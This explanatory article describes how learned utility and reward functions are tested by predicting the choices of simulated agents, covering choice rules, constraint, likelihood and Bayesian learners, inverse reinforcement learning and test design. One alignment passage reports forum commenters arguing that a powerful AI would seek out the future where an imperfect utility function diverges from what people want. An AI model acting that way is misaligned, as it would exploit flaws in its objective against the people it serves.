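# Testing learned utility functions by predicting the choices of simulated agents whose preferences change

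## Why simulated agents are used to test utility learning

A utility function assigns each outcome an agent might bring about a number that measures how much the agent wants it. Utility learning means estimating this function from a record of what the agent chose and from which options, and a method for doing so is called a utility learner. When one decision leads to the next, as in driving through traffic, researchers usually call the function a reward function and the task inverse reinforcement learning.

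*Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) mentions using estimates of an agent's utilities to predict what it will do in a new environment, to imitate it, and to judge how valuable some behaviour is from its point of view. (The paper uses "utility learning" more narrowly, for recovering an agent's attitude to risk when its rewards are already known.) All of these uses can go wrong if the estimate is wrong, and nobody can look up a person's true utilities to check it. So researchers often test a learner on a simulated agent first. They choose the utilities of a program, let it make decisions, show the learner some of those decisions, and compare the utilities the learner infers with the ones they chose.

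### Expected utility and the influence diagram

Most choices lead to an outcome only with some probability. Such a choice is usually valued by its expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome given the choice. In symbols, EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o), where a is the choice, o runs over the outcomes and u is the utility function.

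An influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem that keeps the probabilities and the utilities apart. Decision analysts developed it in the 1970s, and much of the early work on utility learning uses it. *Evaluating influence diagrams with decision circuits* (2012) has a very small one, in which a friend decides whether to bring an umbrella. It needs three nodes:

- a chance node, Weather, which carries a table of probabilities;
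- a decision node, Umbrella, whose states are the friend's options;
- a utility node, with arrows coming in from both of the others, because how she fares depends on the weather and on what she brought.

An arrow into a decision node means the decision maker knows the value of the node the arrow comes from before she decides. Here no arrow runs from Weather to Umbrella, because she has to decide before she sees the sky. If she listened to a forecast first, the diagram would have a Forecast node with an arrow into Umbrella, and her plan would need a choice for each possible forecast.

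Suppose the chance of rain is 0.3 and her utilities are these:

| | Rain (0.3) | Dry (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the umbrella | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Leaves it at home | 0 | 1 |

Taking it has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.74, and leaving it has 0.7 × 1 = 0.70, so if she maximises expected utility she takes it. Solving the diagram means working out the best option at every decision node. An observer who knows her utilities can solve it and then replace the decision node with a chance node containing her predicted choice, a step that *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (2013) describes. A utility learner does the reverse, starting with the diagram, the probabilities and the choices, and working out the utilities in the table.

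Her behaviour can change because her utilities change or because the problem does. If she comes to dislike carrying the umbrella, so that the 0.8 in the table falls to 0.7, her utilities have changed, and she now leaves it at home (expected utility 0.67 with it, 0.70 without). If the chance of rain drops to 0.2 instead, she also leaves it at home (0.76 with it, 0.80 without), but her utilities are the same. This is a problem change, meaning a change in the options, probabilities or information.

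Influence diagrams are also used in AI safety. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), for example, the decision maker is a machine learning system that recommends a calorie intake, and the utility is the user's fitness.

### Choice rules, and an agent with known utilities

What an agent does depends on both its utilities and its choice rule, which turns utilities into choices or into probabilities of choices. The friend with the umbrella follows the simplest rule, always taking the best option. Researchers use many other rules, according to Lazzati and Metelli's survey of inverse reinforcement learning. Some assume the agent comes within a small margin of the best, some assume it does its best subject to constraints, and some assume it picks each action with a probability that grows with the action's value.

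The logit rule belongs to this last family. Under it, the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its utility times a consistency parameter, usually written β:

P(a) = exp(β · u(a)) / Σ exp(β · u(b)), where b runs over all the options on offer.

When β is 0, the agent chooses at random. As β grows, it chooses the best option more often, and in the limit it always does (ties aside). When outcomes are uncertain, expected utility replaces u.

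In a simple example, each option is a pair of numbers giving the amounts of two attributes. The simulated agent weights the attributes 2 and 1, so the utility of (x, y) is 2x + y, and it chooses by the logit rule with a consistency of 1. If the options are (1, 0) and (0, 1), their utilities are 2 and 1, and the agent chooses the first with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or about 0.731.

So this agent takes the option it wants less about 27 times in 100. These choices make its utilities harder to learn in one way, but their frequency also gives information about how strongly it prefers the other option. An agent that always took the best option would pick (1, 0) every time, whether its weights were (2, 1) or (50, 1), so its choices on this pair wouldn't show how much more it wanted the first attribute. If an agent picks (1, 0) with probability 0.731 and its consistency is known to be 1, the two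 utilities must differ by exactly 1.

### What can be checked, and on whom

*Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska and Koller, 2000) explains why asking people for their utilities, instead of inferring them, works poorly. Analysts can ask an expert for probabilities, but nobody is an expert on another person's utilities, which may differ from everyone else's, so each person has to supply the whole function. In the paper's example of prenatal testing, an outcome combines the test taken, the health of the fetus, a possible miscarriage, what the parents know and the chance of a later pregnancy. There are 108 distinct outcomes, or 66 without the very unlikely ones. Interviewers in this field covered about 10 outcomes an hour, so one complete interview would take more than six hours. Practitioners told Chajewska and Koller that inconsistent answers become much more likely after the first few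 questions, as people tire. The paper's statistical model therefore treats each stated utility as the real one plus random error, so even a patient's own answers are only a noisy measure of the utilities the learner is supposed to recover.

According to the encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists think a preference is a kind of judgement that explains a person's choices, and so is distinct from them. On that view, a learner could predict a person's choices perfectly and still be wrong about what explains them. Revealed preference theory instead identifies preferences with choices, and it has recent defenders, at least for use in empirical economics. If they are right, much less about a person's preferences is hidden from an observer. Either way, a tester who has only the person's choices has to judge the learner by its predictions.

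Testers usually evaluate a learned utility function on held-out decisions, which the agent made but the learner did not see before predicting them. The learner assigns a probability to each option, and the tester uses a scoring rule such as the log loss to compare those probabilities with the agent's choice. This works for both people and programs. *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011) describes the single-agent methods of its field roughly as follows: assume that the behaviour is a nearly optimal solution to some unknown decision problem, and find a utility function that explains it. Predicting held-out decisions is then the natural way to test that utility function.

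A learner can predict held-out choices accurately even when its learned utility function is wrong. Suppose an agent has weights (2, 1) and the learner estimates them as (3, 2). For a choice between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the learner's prediction is perfect, because the utilities differ by 1 under both sets of weights and the probability of choosing the first option is still 0.731. For a choice between (1, 0) and (0, 2), the agent is indifferent, with a utility of 2 for each option, and takes the first option half the time. The learned weights give utilities of 3 and 4, so the predicted probability of the first option is 0.269. If every held-out choice were of the first kind, the score would not reveal the error. A tester who built the agent can find it by comparing the learned weights with the true ones.

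Simulated agents also make predicted probabilities easier to judge. The tester sets the agent's utilities and choice rule, and can therefore calculate the true probability of each choice and compare it with the prediction. With a person, the tester sees only which option they choose. Checking a predicted probability of 0.731 would require giving the same person the same choice many times, and even 100 repetitions would pin down the frequency only to within about nine percentage points either way. People would get bored or start answering from memory long before that.

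Simulated agents are probably most useful for testing when preferences change. Suppose a person who has always picked one option suddenly picks the other. It might be a slip, a new taste, or a change in the situation that the observer missed, and the observer may never be able to tell which from the record of choices. A tester who programmed the change into a simulated agent knows when it happened and how large it was, and can count how many decisions the learner needed to catch up.

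These tests are limited because the simulated agent follows whatever rule the tester gave it. If the learner assumes the same rule, the test shows that the learner can succeed when its assumptions hold, but people may not satisfy those assumptions.

### Origins

The idea of learning utilities from behaviour grew out of frustration with questionnaires, at least in this area of computer science. In 2000, Chajewska and Koller responded with a statistical method that learned from a database of other people's partly elicited utilities, so that a new person would have fewer questions to answer. They tested it on both synthetic utilities and real ones from prenatal diagnosis. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, proposed asking questions only until the expected loss from acting on an imperfect estimate fell below a set threshold.

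Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit (2001), in *Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior*, inferred an agent's utility function from its choices instead of asking about its preferences. Hansen, Lok and Poulsen (2005) describe the method and build on it in *Learning Utility Functions by Imputing*, a student project at Aalborg University. The method represents the agent's problem as a decision tree and assumes that the agent is rational, so whatever it chose must have had a higher expected utility than the alternatives. Each observed choice therefore rules out some utility functions, and the method picks one of the remaining functions that is likely under a prior probability distribution. Hansen and colleagues also repeat a condition from the 2001 paper that the observed agent must not be running a similar learning algorithm, because the two could end up predicting each other's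 predictions without end.

The weak point is the assumption that people choose rationally. The friend might take her umbrella on Monday and leave it on Tuesday, even though the forecast and her table of utilities are the same. A strict learner can fit both choices only by assigning the two options the same expected utility. After enough contradictions like this, the only function that fits may be the trivial one, which gives every outcome the same utility. That function is consistent with anything she could do, so it can't help predict her choices.

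Nielsen and Jensen (2004), in *Learning a decision makers utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior*, thought that the assumption of consistent behaviour rarely holds in real decision problems, and they treated inconsistent choices as random deviations from an underlying true utility function. A learner can then treat a choice that conflicts with an earlier one as a slip, and keep what it learned from the earlier choice. They proposed two algorithms, one that learns from a batch of observations and one that adapts as observations arrive. They meant the second especially for decision makers whose preferences change over time. They reported that both algorithms converged toward the true utility function from even very small sets of observations, which can be established only where the true function is known.

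People's inconsistencies may not be random. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman (2016) later built learners for agents that make systematic errors because they hold false beliefs or fail to keep to their plans when the time comes. A learner that treated these errors as random would miss the pattern in them.

Writers on AI alignment took up this research, calling it "utility extraction", because they hoped that an AI which could infer human preferences might be built to share them. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Utility Extraction* divides the field into learning from a database of utilities already elicited, refining one person's utilities by asking the most informative questions, and learning from observed behaviour. It credits Nielsen and Jensen with the first algorithms that could handle inconsistent behaviour. A LessWrong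 post, *a brief tutorial on preferences in ai*, recommends their paper for much the same reason, but notes that neuroeconomists had found at least three valuation systems that produce human choices, and that only one of the three resembles an underlying true utility function.

Commenters on that post were more critical. One argued that an imperfect utility function is useless to a very powerful AI, which would find the one future where the function differs from what the person really wants. Another replied that the function might at least be accurate enough to keep everyone alive if someone tested it first, but admitted that nobody yet knew how to test it. A third wanted to add a "preference testing" step to the tutorial, to find out how far a model's predictions can be trusted once it is good enough to predict a person's future behaviour.

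## How utility learners turn past choices into predictions

To score a learner on a held-out decision, a tester needs a probability for each option. Some learners produce these probabilities directly. Others produce only a table of utilities or a single predicted choice, so the tester has to convert that output into probabilities, and the choice of conversion can change the score substantially.

### Learning by constraints

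A learner of the kind that began with the 2001 method turns each observed choice into an inequality between expected utilities, called a constraint. Hansen and colleagues work through a small example with two decisions. Call the options at the first decision A and B. The agent then sees a signal, say green or red, and chooses X or Y. One of three outcomes follows, with utilities v1, v2 and v3, each between 0 and 1. The signal is green with probability 0.3 after A and 0.75 after B. The probabilities of the outcomes depend on the signal and the second choice:

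| Signal | Second choice | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | X | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Green | Y | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Red | X | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Red | Y | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The learner sees the agent choose B, get a green signal and choose Y. The second choice is the easy one to use. Y must have been better than X after green, so

0.1v1 + 0.4v2 + 0.5v3 > 0.4v1 + 0.2v2 + 0.4v3,

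which simplifies to −0.3v1 + 0.2v2 + 0.1v3 > 0. In words, v1 is lower than a weighted average of the other two utilities, with v2 counting double. If the possible utilities fill a cube with sides of length 1, this one choice rules out exactly half of it.

Many points in the other half would explain the choice equally well, and the learner has to pick one. Hansen and colleagues take the centre of the largest sphere that fits inside the allowed region. The distance from a point p to the boundary of a constraint c · v > 0 is c · p divided by the length of c. The centre is the point p that allows the largest radius r, where p must be at least r from every constraint boundary and every side of the cube. Standard linear programming software finds it quickly. Here the centre is (0.308, 0.692, 0.692). Chajewska and colleagues used a prior distribution for this step, so their method needs more information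 at the start.

The first choice is harder to use. B was better than A, but the value of each depends on what the agent would have done after a red signal, which the learner has never seen. An exact treatment would have to work out a separate constraint for each possibility, X after red and Y after red. With more decisions, the number of combinations soon becomes impractical, so the Aalborg group tried two shortcuts.

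One is to loosen the constraint until it can't exclude the true utilities. FLUF, a method that Hansen had developed with others in 2004, gives the chosen option every benefit of the doubt. For each outcome separately, it uses the highest probability that any choice after red could give it. Those probabilities are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6, which add up to 1.6, so no real choice could produce them all. For the rejected option it uses the lowest probabilities, which are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. After weighting by the chance of each signal, the constraint becomes

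0.15v1 + 0.475v2 + 0.525v3 > 0.10v1 + 0.19v2 + 0.29v3.

Every coefficient on the left is larger than its counterpart on the right, so the inequality holds for any utilities that aren't all zero, and the learner gains nothing from seeing the agent choose B. (Hansen and colleagues print a different inequality because of arithmetic errors, but theirs doesn't rule out any more utilities either.) The estimate stays at (0.308, 0.692, 0.692), and an agent with those utilities would be indifferent between A and B. So FLUF can fail to reproduce even the choices it learned from. In a trial by Hansen and colleagues, it correctly predicted only about 80% of them.

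The other shortcut is to fill in the missing decisions with guesses, which the Aalborg project calls imputing. Its method Utility Iteration takes the current estimate and asks what an agent with those utilities would do after red. At (0.308, 0.692, 0.692), X has an expected utility of 0.654 and Y has 0.577, so the method records X as if it had seen it. The agent's whole plan is now "known", no loosening is needed, and the choice of B gives the constraint v3 > v2. (The project's other new method, Imputing by Comparison, differs only in how it makes the guesses.)

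A filled-in guess can be wrong, and in this example it leads to an estimate that contradicts it. Adding the new constraint moves the centre of the largest sphere to about (0.24, 0.42, 0.76). An agent with those utilities would choose Y after red, because Y has an expected utility of 0.57 and X has 0.47. The new estimate still explains both observed choices, though A and B are now nearly tied.

This problem is small enough to solve exactly. The two observed choices imply that v1 < v2 < v3, and that v2 lies more than a third of the way from v1 to v3. The utilities that meet these conditions take up one ninth of the cube. Filling in leaves two ninths of the cube, and loosening leaves half. In this example, filling in narrows the possible utilities much more than loosening does, but it relies on a guess. Hansen and colleagues could not tell from theory whether wrong guesses would reinforce one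 another over time. They showed that guesses can produce contradictory constraints even when the agent never changes, so a method that fills in decisions also needs a way to resolve conflicts.

### Adding a choice rule to a single prediction

A constraint learner produces one set of utilities and models the agent as always choosing the option with the highest utility. It therefore assigns that option a probability of 1 and the others 0. The log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the chosen option, so the learner's loss is a perfect 0 when it is right and infinite when it is wrong. Its average loss is infinite even if it gets only one decision in a thousand wrong.

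*Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) borrows from economics the distinction between a normative model, which specifies the best behaviour given some utility function, and a descriptive model, which represents observed behaviour. Constraint learning produces a normative model, but the log loss tests a descriptive one, so the tester has to add a choice rule, usually the logit rule with some value of the consistency parameter β.

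The choice of β then matters a lot. In the last estimate above, Y is better than X after red by about 0.098. This is what the logit rule does with that difference:

| β | Probability of Y | Log loss if the agent chooses Y | Log loss if it chooses X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 1.30 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 4.91 |

The learned utilities are the same in every row. The 0.098 came from fitting a sphere into a region, so there is no reason to expect it to match how strongly the agent prefers Y. If a tester sets β to 1 for a constraint learner and compares it with a rival that estimated β from the data, the rival may predict better for reasons largely unrelated to the quality of its utilities.

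Fitting β for the constraint learner too, on held-out training decisions, makes the comparison fairer. If β is instead fitted on the decisions that produced the constraints, and the estimate explains all of them, a larger β always fits better and the predictions go back to 0 and 1.

Testers could also use a cruder rule that gives the predicted option a fixed probability, such as 0.9, and divides the rest among the other options. This avoids infinite losses and doesn't require utilities, but it treats a near tie the same as an overwhelming preference. Whichever rule they use, it seems sensible to also report the share of choices the learner predicted correctly, since that doesn't depend on the rule.

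### Learning by likelihood

A likelihood learner assumes a choice rule and looks for the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. If the decisions are independent, the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. Products of many small numbers are awkward to compute, so researchers maximise the sum of the logarithms instead. IISc's *Lecture 23 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives this sum, taken over people and time, for the discrete choice models that economists use. Maximising it is the same as minimising the total log loss on the training decisions, so the learner trains on the same measure that the tester later applies to held-out decisions.

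Take the agent from the previous section, which weights two attributes 2 and 1 and follows the logit rule with β = 1. Suppose that in 100 choices between (1, 0) and (0, 1) it picks the first option 73 times, and in 100 choices between (1, 0) and (0, 2) it picks the first 50 times. Under the logit rule, the difference between two utilities is the logarithm of the odds. The first set of choices gives

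w1 − w2 = ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 0.99,

where w1 and w2 are the weights, and the second gives w1 − 2w2 = 0. The most likely weights are therefore about 1.99 and 0.99. The learner can now predict a decision unlike any it has seen, such as a choice among (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). It gives them probabilities of 0.245, 0.091 and 0.664. The true ones are 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665.

The rule contains β and the utilities only as a product, so doubling one and halving the other doesn't change the predicted choices. A learner that estimates both must therefore fix the scale of the utilities, for example by requiring them to lie between 0 and 1. How it fixes the scale doesn't affect its predictions.

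*Learning Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility and Blame* (2018) uses a choice rule in which the probability of a decision is linearly proportional to its expected utility, rather than to an exponential of it, and assumes that utilities are non-negative. The paper defends this rule as a simple way of stating that agents more often choose what is better for them, and says the linearity is not critical to its work.

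The linearity can be critical in a prediction test. Under the linear rule, if the agent picks (1, 0) over (0, 1) 73% of the time, w1 must be 2.7 times w2. If it picks (1, 0) over (0, 2) half the time, w1 must be exactly twice w2. No pair of weights fits both. The most likely compromise is a ratio of about 2.3, which predicts 70% and 53%, and more data from this agent would not remove the error. A learner with the linear rule would do poorly here even though it correctly identifies what the agent wants more of.

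Likelihood learners also have trouble with a short, consistent record. If the agent has picked (1, 0) over (0, 1) five times out of five, the likelihood keeps rising as the estimated difference between the utilities grows, so no finite difference maximizes it. After only five choices, the predicted probabilities approach the same 1 and 0 that made the constraint learner impossible to score.

### Bayesian learning

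A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each of many candidate utility functions. The probabilities it assigns before any choices are observed are called the prior. It multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability of the observed choices under that candidate, then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior. Evans and colleagues call this Bayesian inverse planning when it inverts a model of how an agent makes decisions.

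To predict a new choice, the learner averages over the posterior:

P(a | data) = Σ P(a | u) · P(u | data), where u runs over the candidate utility functions.

Averaging the utilities before applying the choice rule gives a different prediction from averaging the choice probabilities. Suppose the posterior is split evenly between two candidates. In one, option a's utility is 4 higher than option b's, and in the other the two are equal. With β = 1, the candidates predict that the agent will choose option a with probabilities 0.98 and 0.50, which average to 0.74. The average difference in utility is 2, which would give a probability of 0.88. This prediction is too confident because it leaves out the learner's doubt about which candidate is right.

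With a prior, five choices out of five are no longer a problem. Suppose the prior makes every probability of choosing (1, 0) equally likely. Under the logit rule with β = 1, this is the same as a bell-shaped prior on the difference in utility, centred on zero. After five choices of (1, 0), the learner predicts it again with probability 6/7. If the agent then chooses (0, 1), the log loss is high but finite, at 1.95.

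The same approach better reflects the uncertainty in the constraint learner's problem, where the agent chose B and then Y after green. If the agent always maximises expected utility, those two choices imply that v2 lies between one third of the way and all the way from v1 to v3. After red, the agent will choose Y if v2 is less than two thirds of the way up, and X if it is more. Under a prior that treats every point in the cube as equally likely, both ranges are equally probable, so the Bayesian prediction is 0.5 for each option. FLUF would predict X and Utility Iteration would predict Y, though the evidence favours neither.

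The prior is an extra assumption, so testers should check where it came from. Chajewska and Koller estimated theirs from their database as a mixture of several bell curves, each representing a group of people with similar preferences. In a simulation, a tester could draw the known agents from the learner's own prior, which would favor the learner.

When the options vary continuously, a table can't list a utility for every option, so researchers often use a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over curves. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives an example in which each act is a number between 1 and 9 and one agent learns another's utility curve from its choices. The paper also allows for agents that can't rank all their options. Such an agent may narrow a set of options down to several without choosing between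 them, so the learner assigns a probability to each subset that might remain. A tester would then have to score predictions about subsets rather than single options.

### From rewards to actions in sequential problems

When one action leads to the next, a learner can't predict what an agent will do from a reward function alone. For example, a driver may turn into an unpleasant street because of where it leads. The learner has to plan, using the rewards to work out how good each action is, including its later consequences.

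Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, set out this step for an agent in a Markov decision process, which is a model with a set of states, a set of actions, and known probabilities of moving from one state to another. The agent values the total of its future rewards, each discounted by a factor γ for every step it has to wait. The value of an action in a given state, written Q*(s, a), is the expected discounted total if the agent takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards. The logit rule then applies to these values, and not to the immediate rewards:

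P(a | s) = exp(β · Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q*(s, b)), where b runs over the actions available in state s.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The learner computes the values from a reward function, computes a policy from the values, and predicts choices from the policy.

Suppose an agent can go left for a reward of 1 now or right for a reward of 2 two steps later. With γ = 0.9, going right is worth 2 × 0.9² = 1.62, and with β = 1 the agent goes right with probability 0.65. With γ = 0.7, going right is worth 0.98, and the probability falls to just under a half. If γ is 0.9 but a roadblock adds two steps on the right, the value is 1.31 and the probability is 0.58. The rewards are the same in all three cases. A learner that has recovered them and has the roadblock in its model of the environment can plan again and adjust its prediction, while one that only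 copied the agent's past frequencies would still predict 0.65.

This model is slightly odd in that it values each action as if the agent will behave perfectly from then on, even though the same rule has the agent making mistakes at every later step. A known agent built to anticipate its own mistakes would value actions somewhat differently, so a learner using this rule would mispredict its choices even with the correct rewards.

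Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis estimate the rewards by Bayesian methods, and they put a prior on β too, so the learner does not have to know in advance how consistent the agent is. Adding up over every possible reward function is out of the question, so they draw samples. One of their two procedures goes as follows:

1. Draw a reward function and a value of β from the prior.
2. Plan with them to get a policy.
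3. Calculate how probable the agent's observed actions are under that policy.
4. Move to the new candidate if it makes the actions more probable than the current one does. If it makes them less probable, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, and otherwise stay.

Over many repetitions, the candidates the procedure visits become a sample from the posterior. The probabilities of moving between states cancel out of the comparison in step 4 because they don't depend on the agent's preferences. They are still necessary for step 2, which takes the most computation because each new candidate requires solving the whole planning problem again.

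A tester who wants predictions can average the action probabilities over the sampled policies. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis mainly wanted a policy that serves the agent's preferences better than the agent's own behaviour does. They tested their method on randomly generated decision processes and mazes, measured how far the resulting policy fell short of the best one, and reported clear improvements over the agent they had observed. Such a policy is unsuitable for predicting that agent because it doesn't reproduce the agent's mistakes. If the agent takes the worse action 27% of the time and the improved policy always takes the better one, the policy will mispredict the agent about 27% of the time.

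Other methods for sequential problems resemble constraint learning. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis discuss choosing from that set the reward function with the largest gap between the best action and the second best. They object that this requires a good estimate of the optimal policy, which is hard to get if the agent rarely visits some states, and that some problems have no gap. This method also produces a reward function without a choice rule, so it has the same difficulty with the log loss.

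The maximum entropy approach is better suited to a prediction test. It finds the least committal distribution over actions that still matches the average features of the observed behaviour, such as how often a driver uses motorways. This distribution has the same exponential form as the logit rule. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis point out that the resulting policy is guaranteed to stay close to the agent's, so it will almost certainly do neither much better nor much worse than the agent. They count this as a limitation, but it is an advantage when the goal is to predict the agent's choices.

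A tester may have a reward function but no choice rule to go with it. One participant in an online discussion of AI alignment had looked for a way to test whether an inferred reward function predicts what a system does, and had found only tests of how much true reward a policy trained on it would earn. The participant suggested training policies on the inferred reward from a range of starting conditions and mixing them. If seven out of ten trained policies go left in some state, the predicted probability of going left is 0.7, which the tester can compare with the system's behaviour.

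This produces probabilities without anyone having to choose β. But the 0.7 measures how much the training runs differ, which may be unrelated to how consistent the agent is. In an easy problem, all ten runs may find the same best route, so the mixture gives it a probability of 1 even if the agent takes a different route a quarter of the time. In a hard problem, the runs may differ only because some stopped before finding a good policy. More training would then change the prediction even though the reward function being tested stayed the same.

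## Building the agents and their decision problems

A tester builds the decision problem before the agent, because the choices an agent faces determine how much its behaviour can show about its utilities. The tester usually chooses the structure of the problem, fills in the probabilities, draws the agent's utilities, fixes its choice rule, and then lets it make decisions. Afterwards, the tester checks that the decisions are worth predicting, and redraws the probabilities or utilities if they aren't.

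### The decision problem

The simplest structure is a one-shot choice, repeated with new options each time. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) uses this structure for booking flights. The utility of a flight is a weighted sum of its features, using the user's eight weights. In each round the user and an assistant see three new flights, and the assistant has to work out which one the user wants. Problems like this are easy to generate in large numbers, and because they require no planning, a wrong prediction can't be the result of bad planning.

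In a sequential problem, such as finding a way through a maze, a learner can know the utilities exactly and still mispredict the agent by planning badly. Testers need sequential problems if the learner is meant to handle them, but it makes sense to try one-shot problems first.

The tester also has to choose between one problem designed by hand and many random ones. With a hand-made problem, the tester can make the options close in value and can trace each wrong prediction to its cause, but the learner may happen to suit that problem. Random problems show whether a result holds more generally, though many of them are uninformative.

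One reason is the way testers fill in the probabilities. An easy method is to draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each outcome and divide by the total. If the utilities are also random numbers between 0 and 1, the difference in expected utility between two options has a standard deviation of about 0.07 with ten outcomes, and only about 0.02 with a hundred. The differences are small because every option spreads its probability over all the outcomes and so is worth roughly the average. Testers can make them larger by having each option lead mainly to a few outcomes.

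### The agent's utilities and choice rule

*PREF-XAI* (2026) tests a method that learns which explanations of a machine learning model's output a user prefers. The paper gives its simulated user a random weight between 0 and 1 for each criterion, then scales the weights to add up to 1. The stated aim is to cover a broad range of possible preferences.

With many attributes, though, agents drawn this way have quite similar preferences. If the differences between options on each attribute are independent and follow the same bell curve, a predictor that has learned nothing and weights every attribute equally will pick the agent's preferred option about 83% of the time. This happens because all the weights are positive and few are far from the average.

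Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, draw utilities that are harder to guess. Each simulated participant cares about only two or three of ten attributes. The weights on those attributes are positive or negative, with absolute values between 1.5 and 3, and the rest are zero. Equal weights would be useless for predicting such an agent's choices. This sparsity also resembles their human data, in which most people's fitted preferences were concentrated on a few attributes. But this sparsity favours any learner that assumes most weights are zero.

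Some learners also need simulated agents to train on. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), which trains language models to imitate a Bayesian learner, generates a few thousand training episodes for each task and checks that none of their hidden states appear in the test set. Without this check, a learner could do well on the test by memorizing agents from the training episodes.

The next choice is whether the agent makes mistakes. A perfectly consistent agent is a good first test, since any wrong prediction must then come from the learner or from a shortage of data. Noisy agents are more like people and are needed to test whether a learner can recover from a misleading choice.

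Testers should check the typical utility differences in their problem before setting β for an agent that follows the logit rule. With β at 1, the friend with the umbrella would take it only 51% of the time, which is close to chance.

Wojtowicz and colleagues set β to 2 and gave each simulated participant 20 choices. Using choices alone, their method predicted 58.7% of held-out choices about moral dilemmas and 64.7% of those about films. Those figures are low partly because the participants choose noisily and partly because 20 choices provide little data. Scoring a predictor that uses the true weights would separate the two causes.

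If the agent's preferences are going to change partway through, the tester programs the change at this stage too.

### Generating and checking the decisions

For each decision, the program draws the options and any signals the agent sees, and then the agent chooses. The learner's record should contain the options, what the agent knew, and what it chose. The tester keeps the true probability of each choice in a separate file. It also helps to draw the agent's slips from a separate stream of random numbers from the options and signals, so that the tester can rerun the same problems with a more consistent agent.

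Testers usually vary the amount of data to see whether the error shrinks. *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (2026) simulates groups of 300 to 1,500 users who make about 20 choices each, and reserves roughly the last half of each user's choices for testing.

Before running any learner, the tester should make sure that no option is best in every situation the agent will face. Suppose the friend now hears a forecast before she decides. Her utilities are still 0.6 and 0.8 for taking the umbrella in rain and in dry weather, and 0 and 1 for leaving it at home, so she takes it whenever the chance of rain is above 0.25. It rains on 30% of days. If the forecast is right 80% of the time, the chance of rain is 0.63 after a forecast of rain and 0.10 after a forecast of dry weather, so she takes the umbrella only when the forecast is rain. If the forecast is right only 55%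 of the time, the two chances are 0.34 and 0.26. Both are above 0.25, so she takes the umbrella whatever the forecast, and predicting her choice doesn't test the learner.

Every utility should also affect some decision. To check this, the tester moves each utility across its range while holding the others fixed, and looks for a choice that changes. With the 80% forecast, all four of the friend's utilities pass. A utility fails if its outcome is equally likely whatever the agent does. If her train is late as often with the umbrella as without it, and her dislike of lateness is added to her other utilities, that dislike cancels out whenever she compares her options. No learner could recover that utility from her choices, so it would be unfair to count a wrong estimate of it as an error.

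The third check is how often a predictor would be right if it always guessed the most common option. Suppose it rains on 5% of days and the forecast is right 95% of the time. The friend still follows the forecast, but she leaves the umbrella at home on 90.5% of days. A learner that predicts 91% of her choices correctly is therefore barely better than a predictor that ignores the forecast and always guesses that she leaves the umbrella at home. When all the weights are positive, the tester should also try the equal-weights predictor.

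Decisions can also be too hard to predict. A tester who knows the distribution the utilities came from can calculate what an ideal Bayesian learner would predict after seeing the same choices. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) compares language models with an ideal Bayesian assistant on a flight recommendation task. If the ideal learner predicts poorly, other learners can't be expected to do better on average, and the test needs more training decisions or a more consistent agent.

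### When the learner and the agents share assumptions

A set of decisions can pass all these checks and still make a learner look better than it is. This can happen when the learner's own model of behaviour generates the simulated agent's choices, which is the easiest way to build an agent. In PREF-XAI, for example, the simulated user's true utility function has the same mathematical form as the one the method fits, and only the weights are unknown. A good result then shows that the method can find the weights when its other assumptions are correct.

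This is a reasonable first test, because a learner that fails it has a bug or too little data. But it can't show how the learner will do with other kinds of agents.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their method on both simulated participants and people, which gives some idea of how much the results differ between the two. The method infers a person's preferences from their choices, describes them in words, such as "You prioritize moral integrity", and lets the person correct the description. The simulated participants follow the method's own model, with occasional random mistakes when correcting the description. In moral dilemmas, the corrections raised accuracy on held-out choices by 5.7 percentage points for simulated participants and 2.3 points for people.

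Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. People may systematically overstate or understate some preferences, which the simulation leaves out. The gap may also come from a difference in settings, since the simulation used those of the live experiment, while the figure of 2.3 comes from settings tuned afterwards. The second reason doesn't seem to explain much, because the gain for people with the live settings was only 1.1 points and not statistically significant. Using the same settings for both therefore makes the gap wider.

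The simulation more accurately predicted the method's other benefit, which comes from restricting the model to a few meaningful attributes. For moral dilemmas, this gain was 6.5 points in simulation and 8.1 with people, and for films it was 9.6 in simulation and 6.8 with people. The gain doesn't depend on how people correct the model, which is probably the least realistic part of the simulation.

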